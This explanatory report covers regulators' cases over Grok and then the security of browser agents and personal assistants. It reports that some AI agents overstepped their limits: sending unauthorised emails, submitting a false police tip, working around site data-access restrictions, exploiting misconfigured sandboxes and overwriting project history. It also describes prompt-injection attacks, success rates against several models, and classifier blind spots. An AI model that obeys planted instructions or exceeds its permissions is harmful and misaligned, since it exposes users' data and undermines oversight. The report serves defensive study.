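On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had also found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case for now, without deciding whether X had broken the rules. It said the problem wasn't directly related to the Grok reports that had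 prompted the investigation.

Nine months into the case, Ofcom had made no findings against X over Grok. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first publish a provisional decision and let the company respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

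The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, a law that sets duties for online platforms. The case concerns Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission is examining whether X made a targeted risk assessment before adding Grok, The Paypers reported. On the same day, the Commission announced that it was extending an older investigation into how X recommends posts (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*).

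Vergnolle has since examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok as a potential risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. X could perhaps argue that Grok is a separate service. Vergnolle's argument is good for the version that posts replies on X, but perhaps weaker for the separate app. The Commission hasn't settled the question, and its case was still open in early December.

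The EU has also banned AI nudification tools, with effect from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the surge. The ban is part of the AI Act, a broader law on AI products, so companies can no longer treat nudification only as a content moderation issue for social networks. Vergnolle questions whether adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing the ones X already had to follow.

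## Browser agents: when web pages become part of the prompt

A browser agent is a model that operates a web browser for its user. Strangers can influence the agent by writing text that it will read. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent built in, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds one to Google's browser.

### One booking, page by page

Suppose a person who is logged in to a hotel's website asks a browser agent to cancel a booking if cancellation is still free. The application layer gives the model this request and the current page, either as text or as a screenshot. The model writes an instruction, such as to click on the list of bookings. The software performs the click, captures the page that opens and adds it to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or stops to ask a question.

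A website treats an agent's clicks as the user's own, because they come from the user's browser with the user's login. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages, clicks and types "just as you would". A misled agent can therefore do much of the harm an intruder in the user's browser could, such as sending money, forwarding a private email or deleting files.

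After a few steps, the model's input contains one sentence from the user and several pages by other people. The hotel wrote the cancellation rules, guests wrote the reviews, and advertisers wrote the banners. If the agent opens the user's inbox to find the confirmation, the input can also include text from anyone who knows the email address. The model receives all of this text and the user's request as a single sequence of tokens, so a sentence in a review can affect its next action. Using screenshots doesn't prevent this, because the model can read words in a picture. Screenshots also make text filtering harder.

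Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks the agent to draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like an ordinary business enquiry but contains hidden instructions telling the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the agent does both, the user may not notice anything wrong.

The user's request is harmless, so safety checks also have to cover the incoming pages and the agent's actions. Anthropic points out that a single instruction planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim.

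### Why databases have a boundary and models don't

Web developers dealt with a similar problem long before chatbots. Suppose a hotel's website looks up bookings by surname. A badly designed site pastes whatever the visitor types into a command for its database, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database reveal or change other people's bookings. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as a value to look up.

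Language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, label outside material as data, or scan that material for attacks. These methods can make attacks less likely to work, but they don't make the model enforce the boundary, so David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

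The post compares the model to a "confused deputy", a computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its special permissions on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no fix removes the risk entirely.

Designers should therefore assume that a stranger may gain control of the model, and ask what the stranger could do with its tools. They can then limit the damage with ordinary software rules that don't depend on the model's judgement, so text in a guest review can't change them. For the hotel booking, the software could block every site except the hotel's, or hold the cancellation until the user confirms it.

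David C also cites a stricter principle from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent that has read a guest review could then do only what the reviewer could do, which doesn't include cancelling someone else's booking. This would block the attack, but also the task itself if the reviews and the cancellation button were on the same page. Software could remove the reviews before the page reached the model, but somebody would have to set that up for each website.

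Blocking known phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Logs are more useful because attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it works. David C suggests that a language model may not suit a job where even a small remaining risk is unacceptable. He also warns that prompt injection could follow the same pattern as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become central to many websites whose developers had not protected them.

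This argument is about whether developers of current models can guarantee safety. We can't use it to estimate how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model, the attacker and the interface.

### Attack rates in three interfaces

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks based on what has worked, and it had up to 200 attempts at each goal. It never succeeded in coding tests. When the model used a graphical interface, with the same windows and buttons a person uses, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

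The coding and graphical interface tests used different attacks, although VentureBeat described the change as moving "that same attack" from one to the other. Anthropic and Gray Swan had made a stronger graphical test because an older model, Opus 4.5, had reached 0% on an earlier version. Opus 4.6 also scored 0% against the earlier attacker when it used extended reasoning. Much of the gap between 0% and 78.6% may therefore come from the attacker rather than the interface. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to test coding with an equally strong attacker.

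The graphical test was also small. Its percentages fit 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later tests, so 78.6% would be 11 of them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would be enough to break a scenario 98% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

In three of the 14 situations, all 200 attempts apparently failed, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, because the test scenarios were simplified and the model could always find the planted text.

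In a separate browser test with 389 scenarios and 10 attempts at each, attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios. Anthropic later replaced that test with 129 harder scenarios, so this figure isn't comparable with newer ones.

The table shows newer results, which Anthropic published in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and extended in July with Opus 5. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. The models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and graphical tests and 10 in the browser test.

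| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0%, 0/40 | 0.43%, 3/14 | 5.9%, 19/129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23/40 | 7.14%, 7/14 | 31.5%, 81/129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8/40 | 0.82%, 4/14 | 29.7%, 71/129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7/40 | 2.25%, 4/14 | 0.93%, 9/129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13/40 | 0.54%, 1/14 | 3.70%, 11/129 |

Each test had its own scenarios and attackers, so a higher number in the browser column doesn't by itself mean that browsers are more dangerous. Comparing two models across all three tests is more informative. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar attack rates in coding and on the graphical interface, but in the browser, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. Both models took the same browser test, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that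 resistance to attacks in one interface doesn't guarantee resistance in another.

The safest interface also varies by model. Opus 4.6 did best in coding, but Opus 5 failed at least once in almost a third of its coding scenarios and in only one of 14 scenarios on the graphical interface. The attacker succeeded in about 15 of 200 attempts in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the 0.54% average comes entirely from one scenario.

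Newer models can also be easier to mislead. The rate in the browser test rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.8, released in May, was somewhat less resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor. Mowshowitz suggests in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic probably removed some relevant training because it risked making the model dishonest.

The interface affected how Opus 4.6 behaved even when nobody was attacking it. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took risky steps without permission when coding or using graphical interfaces, and in rare cases sent unauthorised emails. New instructions reduced this behaviour somewhat in coding, but not on graphical interfaces. The system prompts that quickly improved Claude's chat replies may therefore be less useful when the same kind of model operates a computer. Opus 4.6 was also unusually willing to help with harmful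 requests on graphical interfaces, including by making small contributions to chemical weapons work.

It's harder to compare companies. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Google had published attack rates for each interface. A Gray Swan benchmark allows a partial comparison, using 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models, in 28 scenarios covering coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. According to Anthropic, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The gap is large, but the attacks come from a fixed set, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones.

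### Carrying data between websites

Browsers already enforce a same-origin policy, which prevents content from one origin, roughly one website, from reading or interacting with content from another. If a guest has the hotel's site and an email inbox open in two tabs, a script on the hotel's page can't read the email. The guest can still copy text from one tab and paste it into the other, because the policy restricts websites rather than the user.

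A browser agent may be able to do whatever the user can while following instructions from a website. If it reads the user's inbox and then types what it found into a form on another site, the data has moved between sites without any script breaking the browser's same-origin policy.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers for this problem at the University of Washington. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* lists them: Perplexity Comet, Atlas, Brave's Leo AI, the AI Mode in Firefox, Claude for Chrome, Google Chrome with Gemini, and Microsoft Edge with Copilot. The researchers used test websites and prompts to find out what each agent could read on the same site and on other sites, what actions it could take, and what stayed in its chat history.

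The designs varied widely. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site could use the agent to bypass the same-origin policy and, for example, steal content from another site. The site would first have to get a prompt injection past the model, so the study shows what a successful attacker could gain rather than how often attacks succeed.

Some agents also mixed information from different sites. One of the researchers said in a statement quoted by Live Science that this probably happened because the agents were revising and compressing their memory. If an agent summarizes an email and a hotel page together, software may no longer be able to identify which site each sentence came from, and then it can't enforce a boundary between the sites.

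The security firm Trail of Bits had reached a similar conclusion in January. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates attacks that take data out of the browser or confuse one logged-in session with another. The firm doesn't name the products because the affected companies declined to coordinate on disclosing the flaws. It mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents.

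This would fit the NCSC's advice, since ordinary software could enforce the policy even after an attacker had misled the model. But many useful tasks involve moving information between sites. For example, someone who asks an agent to compare two hotels and put the cheaper one in a calendar wants data from two websites to reach a third. The browser would have to allow that transfer while preventing the agent from sending the rest of the calendar to a hotel. It could ask the user which sites may share what, but that would add more questions to a product people use to save time.

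### Safeguards in ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome

The simplest protection in Atlas is logged-out mode, in which the agent uses websites without the user's accounts. A misled agent can still return false information, but it can't read the user's inbox or cancel a booking. OpenAI recommends this mode whenever a task doesn't require an account. Looking up a hotel's cancellation rules, for example, usually doesn't require one.

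For tasks that need an account, OpenAI recommends giving the agent access only to particular sites. An agent logged in only to the hotel's website can't forward the user's email. However, this doesn't protect the booking from an attack in a guest review, because the review is on the site the agent has to use.

Atlas also asks the user to confirm certain sensitive steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In an attack that OpenAI demonstrated, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A confirmation request could prevent this if it showed the recipient and the message, and the user read both. It is less reliable when the harmful action resembles the intended one, such as cancelling the wrong booking, or when users get so many requests that they approve them out of habit.

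OpenAI also advises people to give narrow instructions. If a user tells an agent to go through the inbox and do whatever is necessary, a planted instruction can easily look like part of the job. A request to summarise three particular emails makes a planted instruction harder to disguise.

These limits and warnings can fail to protect users. According to VentureBeat, the security firm PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files through Claude Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, days after its launch. The agent sent the files out through an Anthropic address that the product's network limits allowed. Willison thought Anthropic's advice to watch for suspicious actions was unfair to users who aren't programmers.

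OpenAI also tries to make the model itself harder to mislead. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train another model to attack the Atlas agent. The attacker proposes text to plant, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The attacker can revise the text several times before finalizing it. Some of its attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

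OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. By December 2025, all Atlas users had a version trained this way. OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, an advantage that outside attackers don't have. Still, training against the attacks it finds may not protect the agent from other kinds. OpenAI didn't publish attack rates from before and after the update, so we can't easily judge how much the training helped.

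Anthropic rewards Claude in training for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. Claude for Chrome also has classifiers that scan incoming material for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page. When Anthropic expanded access to the extension, its attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The original safeguards barely helped, lowering the rate to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

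A more cautious classifier can also interrupt harmless work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced safeguards with 15 times fewer false alarms in live use than the previous set. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in three scenarios (0.77%) with the new safeguards and one (0.26%) with the old, a difference that may be due to chance. Many users would probably accept that increase in exchange for far fewer needless interruptions.

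Safeguards that work for one model may not work as well for another. In June, Anthropic reported that its existing safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Mythos 5, which was about equally vulnerable without safeguards, the rate fell only to 6.5%. Anthropic then updated the safeguards, which stopped every attack on Mythos 5 in the test.

The company's strongest safeguards for browser agents are now part of a setting called auto mode. In this mode, probes check incoming material for planted instructions, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

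Some Anthropic products can also switch models during a task. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic includes this switch in its prompt injection tests, which makes sense because Opus 4.8 was the easiest of the five models in the table to mislead in the browser when no other protection was in place.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can show

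In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Seven months later, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 had succeeded in any of its 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the two statements but noted that Anthropic's result holds only with auto mode.

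A test with no successes can't establish that the true rate is zero. Suppose the scenarios were independent random draws from the situations that agents face, and attackers could break a share p of such situations. The chance of seeing no successes would be

(1 − p)¹²⁹

This falls to 5% when p is about 2.3%, so the test would rule out rates above 2.3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%.

Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so the limit shouldn't be based on all 1,290 attempts, which would make it about ten times lower. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and all the successes came from 11 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

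The scenarios also weren't a random sample, because professional testers wrote the attacks and Anthropic made sure the model always saw them. This makes the test much harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack. But a real attacker can look for weaknesses in the latest safeguards. Anthropic developed its updated safeguards in June after Mythos 5 failed in 25 of the same 129 scenarios. It had kept the scenarios out of the models' training, but engineers who know where a safeguard failed may improve it more for those cases than for new ones. The June safeguards and auto mode produced identical results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, so they are probably closely related.

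Opus 4.5 had earlier resisted every attack in the original graphical test when it used extended reasoning. After Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker, at least one attack succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. Neither test included additional safeguards, so auto mode may resist attacks better, but repeating the same 129 scenarios won't show whether it does.

Anthropic expects auto mode to hold up because an attack has to get past two layers independently. If each layer missed 5% of attacks at random, only 0.25% would get past both. But both layers could miss the same attacks. For example, the probes might miss false information about a hotel booking, and the action classifier might miss the resulting cancellation, because both can look ordinary.

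OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the headline suggests. OpenAI doubted that anyone could eliminate prompt injection, but it expected the risk to fall. Anthropic measured how often particular attacks worked, and when it released an earlier version of its safeguards, it wrote that "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection". Opus 5's result is consistent with David C's argument that models lack a built-in boundary, but it shows that software around a model can compensate for much of that weakness, at least against attacks like those in the test. Even Mythos 5, which failed in 71 scenarios without auto mode, failed in none with it.

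A better test would let outsiders adapt their attacks to the live product. Anthropic has run bug bounties in which people attacked its latest model directly, and in July it was still preparing one for Opus 5.

Even a low success rate can matter when many agents read the same page. If a million agents read a planted instruction and 0.1% followed it, the attacker would succeed a thousand times. That might mean a thousand misleading summaries if the agents were logged out, but a thousand people could lose private messages if the agents had access to their email.

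## Assistants with standing access: approval prompts, connectors and messaging apps

A browser agent usually works while its user has the browser open, but a personal assistant with standing access may keep working while its user is asleep. Standing access is permission, given once, to keep using a person's accounts, files or devices. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, can work this way. People install it on their own computers and give it tasks from a messaging app.

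By October, large companies offered similar assistants, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love the help but doesn't trust any of these assistants with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that outsiders could exploit an agent, and that an agent could exceed its instructions on its own. Approval prompts are the usual protection against the second risk.

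### From a text message to a cancelled booking

An assistant reaches other services through connectors, links that let a model read from or act in an email account, a calendar or a hotel's booking system. Connecting five AI apps to 20 services separately would require developers to build 100 links. With a common standard, they only have to make each app and each service support the standard, which takes 25 pieces of work. According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic created one such standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and released it as open source in November 2024. In MCP, the AI app is called the host, and a program that offers it a service's data and tools is called a server.

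Suppose the hotel runs such a server, and a guest texts an assistant to cancel a booking if cancellation is still free. The app requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and required details, such as a booking number. The app adds this list to the model's input, and the model then writes a tool call with the booking number.

The app checks the call against the guest's permission settings, asks the guest for approval if those settings require it, and sends the call to the server. The server checks that this login is allowed to cancel this booking, cancels it and returns a confirmation, which the app adds to the model's input.

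The server can reject a call that has a date where the booking number belongs, or one that is for someone else's booking. But if the guest has two bookings and the model picks the wrong one, the call is still valid. Catching that mistake requires comparing the call with what the guest wanted.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that apps show the details of a call before sending it. These are recommendations, so an app that never asks its user to approve a call can still use the protocol. The protocol's framework for logins is also optional, although servers have to control access in some way.

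Standing access can outlast the situation in which the user granted it. A server's list of tools can change, so an assistant connected to a service that only looks up bookings may later be able to cancel them. The server's operator also writes the descriptions of its tools, and could falsely label a destructive tool as harmless. Under the specification, apps must not trust such labels unless they come from a trusted server.

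When a tool call fails, the app should return the error to the model so that the model can correct a mistake, such as a wrong date, and try again. This makes agents much more useful, but it also lets a model respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same goal.

### OpenClaw and the user as system builder

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, links messaging apps to a model and to tools on the user's devices. One tool runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These commands can read, change or delete almost anything the user can.

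langcraft-flux's *Security & Permissions*, a third-party guide, describes three settings for this tool. One determines which commands may run: none, those on an approved list, or all of them. Another determines when OpenClaw asks the user: never, only for commands that aren't on the list, or every time. The remaining setting determines where commands run, for example directly on the computer or in a sandbox, which confines an agent to limited files and connections.

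According to OpenClaw's documentation, a device that runs any command without asking is following the "default trusted-operator model", and this is "expected behavior, not a bug" unless the user needs something stricter. The default is reasonable if one person owns the computer, sends every message and wants the agent to be able to do anything they can do, but much less so if other people can reach the agent.

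In a company's chat box, the account usually identifies the person giving instructions, but in a messaging app's group chat, any member may be able to give the assistant an order. According to its documentation, OpenClaw includes a security audit command that checks the user's own installation, including whether strangers can trigger the agent and whether a prompt injection in an open chat room could lead to commands on the computer. On its security page, the project describes OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment" and doesn't promise to protect hostile users of a shared gateway from each other.

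OpenClaw users make choices that a company makes for its own app. In claude.ai, Anthropic writes the system prompt and chooses the default permissions, and it can change either for millions of people at once. An OpenClaw user chooses the model, the add-ons, who may send messages and which commands may run. The company behind the model still controls the model's training and any checks on the API, but it may have no way of knowing that one customer's settings let everyone in a group chat run commands on a home computer.

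These settings can also interact in ways that are easy to miss. A cautious user might block the tools that edit files but leave shell commands available outside a sandbox, and the agent could still change files through those commands. OpenClaw's audit checks for this combination, but only if the user runs it, and its automatic repair option deliberately fixes only a few common problems.

Attackers can also exploit add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rates malicious skills as a critical threat because they run code with the agent's full permissions. OpenClaw includes a scanner that searches a skill's code line by line for dangerous patterns. This should catch crude attacks, but an attacker who knows the patterns can try to write code that avoids them.

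### Security flaws and fixes

Some of OpenClaw's flaws were in the controls themselves. GitLab advisories describe one in the list of approved commands. OpenClaw checked a command before the shell expanded its abbreviations, so the command that ran could differ from the one that passed the check. Another flaw affected users who had connected several Google Chat accounts in a certain way. OpenClaw could handle a message to one account under the rules of another.

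*Phase 3*, a setup guide from it-huset, lists several security fixes in versions 2026.2.26 to 2026.3.2, which were apparently released within a week. One stopped an agent inside a sandbox from starting a new session outside it. Another blocked unencrypted connections to other computers unless the user allowed them. Because users install this software themselves, the fixes protect only those who install the update.

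Other companies began to build protection around OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026, last updated in April) describes NemoClaw, which restricts the files and internet addresses an agent can use. If the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the allowed list, NemoClaw intercepts the request, and the operator can approve it. The default list includes GitHub, where developers share code, and the messaging app Telegram. These are useful to an assistant, but a misled agent could also send a private file through them.

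These flaws show what could go wrong, but not how often people were harmed. Because the code is published, outsiders can find and report problems, so a long list of advisories may partly reflect careful inspection. A skilled user can also make OpenClaw stricter than most commercial products, but when users assemble the assistant themselves, safety depends on each user's skill and patience.

### What a 97% approval rate means

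When OpenClaw does ask for approval, it sends the user the exact command, which they can allow once, allow always or deny, according to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Security*. This is a good design for users who read and understand the command. The best figures on whether people do so come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

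Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A worked example shows why that would be dangerous. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, two of which are harmful, and a tired user approves 95% of everything regardless of what it is. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is

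2 × 0.95 = 1.9

and the chance that both get through is 0.95², or about 90%. The user also rejects about 50 harmless actions. The prompts have therefore caused 50 interruptions to the agent's work and prevented almost no harm.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve 998 of the 1,000 actions, or 99.8%, which is more than the tired user does. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, we need to know which actions they reject.

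Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate of 13.6%, about 1.7 of the two harmful actions in the example would get through, which is close to the result for the tired user.

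The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful. The decline during a session fits fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Even with these doubts, 13.6% is low enough to show that requiring a click doesn't make a prompt reliable.

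Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, the rate suggests that people engage more with a description of what the agent intends to do than with one command among hundreds.

Many users also remove the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Many of Claude Code's users have thus loosened the cautious application layer Anthropic built, whereas OpenClaw's users set up a permissive one from the start.

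### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which also protects its browser agents. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where the user can usually undo a change because version control software keeps earlier versions. A classifier checks most other actions before they run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. A plausible excuse from the agent therefore can't affect its decision, and text planted on a web page can't affect it directly. But the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block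 this because the user hadn't identified that job.

To save computing, the classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of harmful actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

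In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code), and the agent overwrites the project's history, which the user probably did not intend.

In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the total blocked to 943, so a distracted person adds very little to the classifier for this kind of command.

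In the example with 1,000 actions, a classifier with these error rates would let through an average of 0.2 to 0.35 of the two harmful actions and block about four harmless ones. The tired user would let through 1.9 harmful actions and block 50 harmless ones. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because the rates come from different tests and versions.

Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

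The outside firm Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had not seen some of the attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the examples it trained or tuned on.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and it concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

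### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

Both kinds of approval depend on a judgement about each action. Developers can also limit which actions an agent can take, or make sure somebody can undo them.

| Control | What it catches | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Mistakes about what the user wanted, if the user reads the prompt | Attention: at ten seconds each, 1,000 prompts take almost three hours | People approve out of habit or switch the prompts off |
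| Approval by a classifier | Destructive actions and actions beyond the request | Extra computing and some needless blocks | It takes a vague remark for permission |
| Narrow permissions | Everything outside the permitted files, sites and tools | Setting up, and tasks the agent can't finish | Wrong settings, software flaws, or harm within the permitted area |
| Reversible actions | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Backups, and delays before an action becomes final | Nobody notices, or the harm can't be undone |

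As with browser agents, narrow permissions still work when the model's judgement fails. An assistant without a cancellation tool can't cancel the wrong booking. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs internet access breaks the isolation.

Sandboxes also tend to fail because of how they are configured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of the company's recent internal tests found misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though without compromising outside systems. Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems it wasn't supposed to. If a leading AI company gets some of these settings wrong, home users of OpenClaw probably do too.

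Making actions reversible works well for file edits but poorly for messages. The hotel could hold each cancellation for an hour before releasing the room, so that a guest who notices the mistake can get the booking back. But nobody can recall a private document once a stranger has read it. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A backup would not have helped, but the classifier stopped the upload.

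The controls work better together. The hotel assistant could look up bookings freely, cancel one only after the guest approves, and allow an hour to undo the cancellation. The guest would be asked for approval once a month instead of dozens of times a day. Making prompts rare may not be enough, since even early in a session the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six. But "Cancel your booking for 13 May?" is much easier to judge than a shell command.

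### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents can overstep even when nobody attacks them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken actions on real websites that it shouldn't have, such as submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data access. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

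On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. This would be harmless on most pages, but the natural example on this one was to fill in the tip form. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

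A content filter would have had little reason to block that sentence, because a real witness might write the same thing. A person who saw an approval prompt naming the police site would probably have stopped the action, but automated tests run at a scale that makes such prompts impractical. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic instead cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, a blunt way to narrow an agent's permissions. This should prevent similar incidents in those tests, but the company will have to find other ways to learn how its agents behave on the live web.

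The cases came from Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so they don't show how often customers' assistants overstep. Most customers also can't copy the remedy, because an assistant without internet access can't do tasks such as cancelling a hotel booking.

### Stopping an agent mid-task

A day after Anthropic's disclosure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an outsider's control. He says they should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task", which he compares to having an emergency brake.

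A stop command has to be enforced outside the model to work. Suppose an assistant's owner texts it "stop". If the app only adds that word to the model's input, whether the assistant stops depends on how the model responds. The app can instead recognise the word itself and refuse to run any further tool calls, whatever the model outputs. The owner can't tell from the messaging interface which design the app uses.

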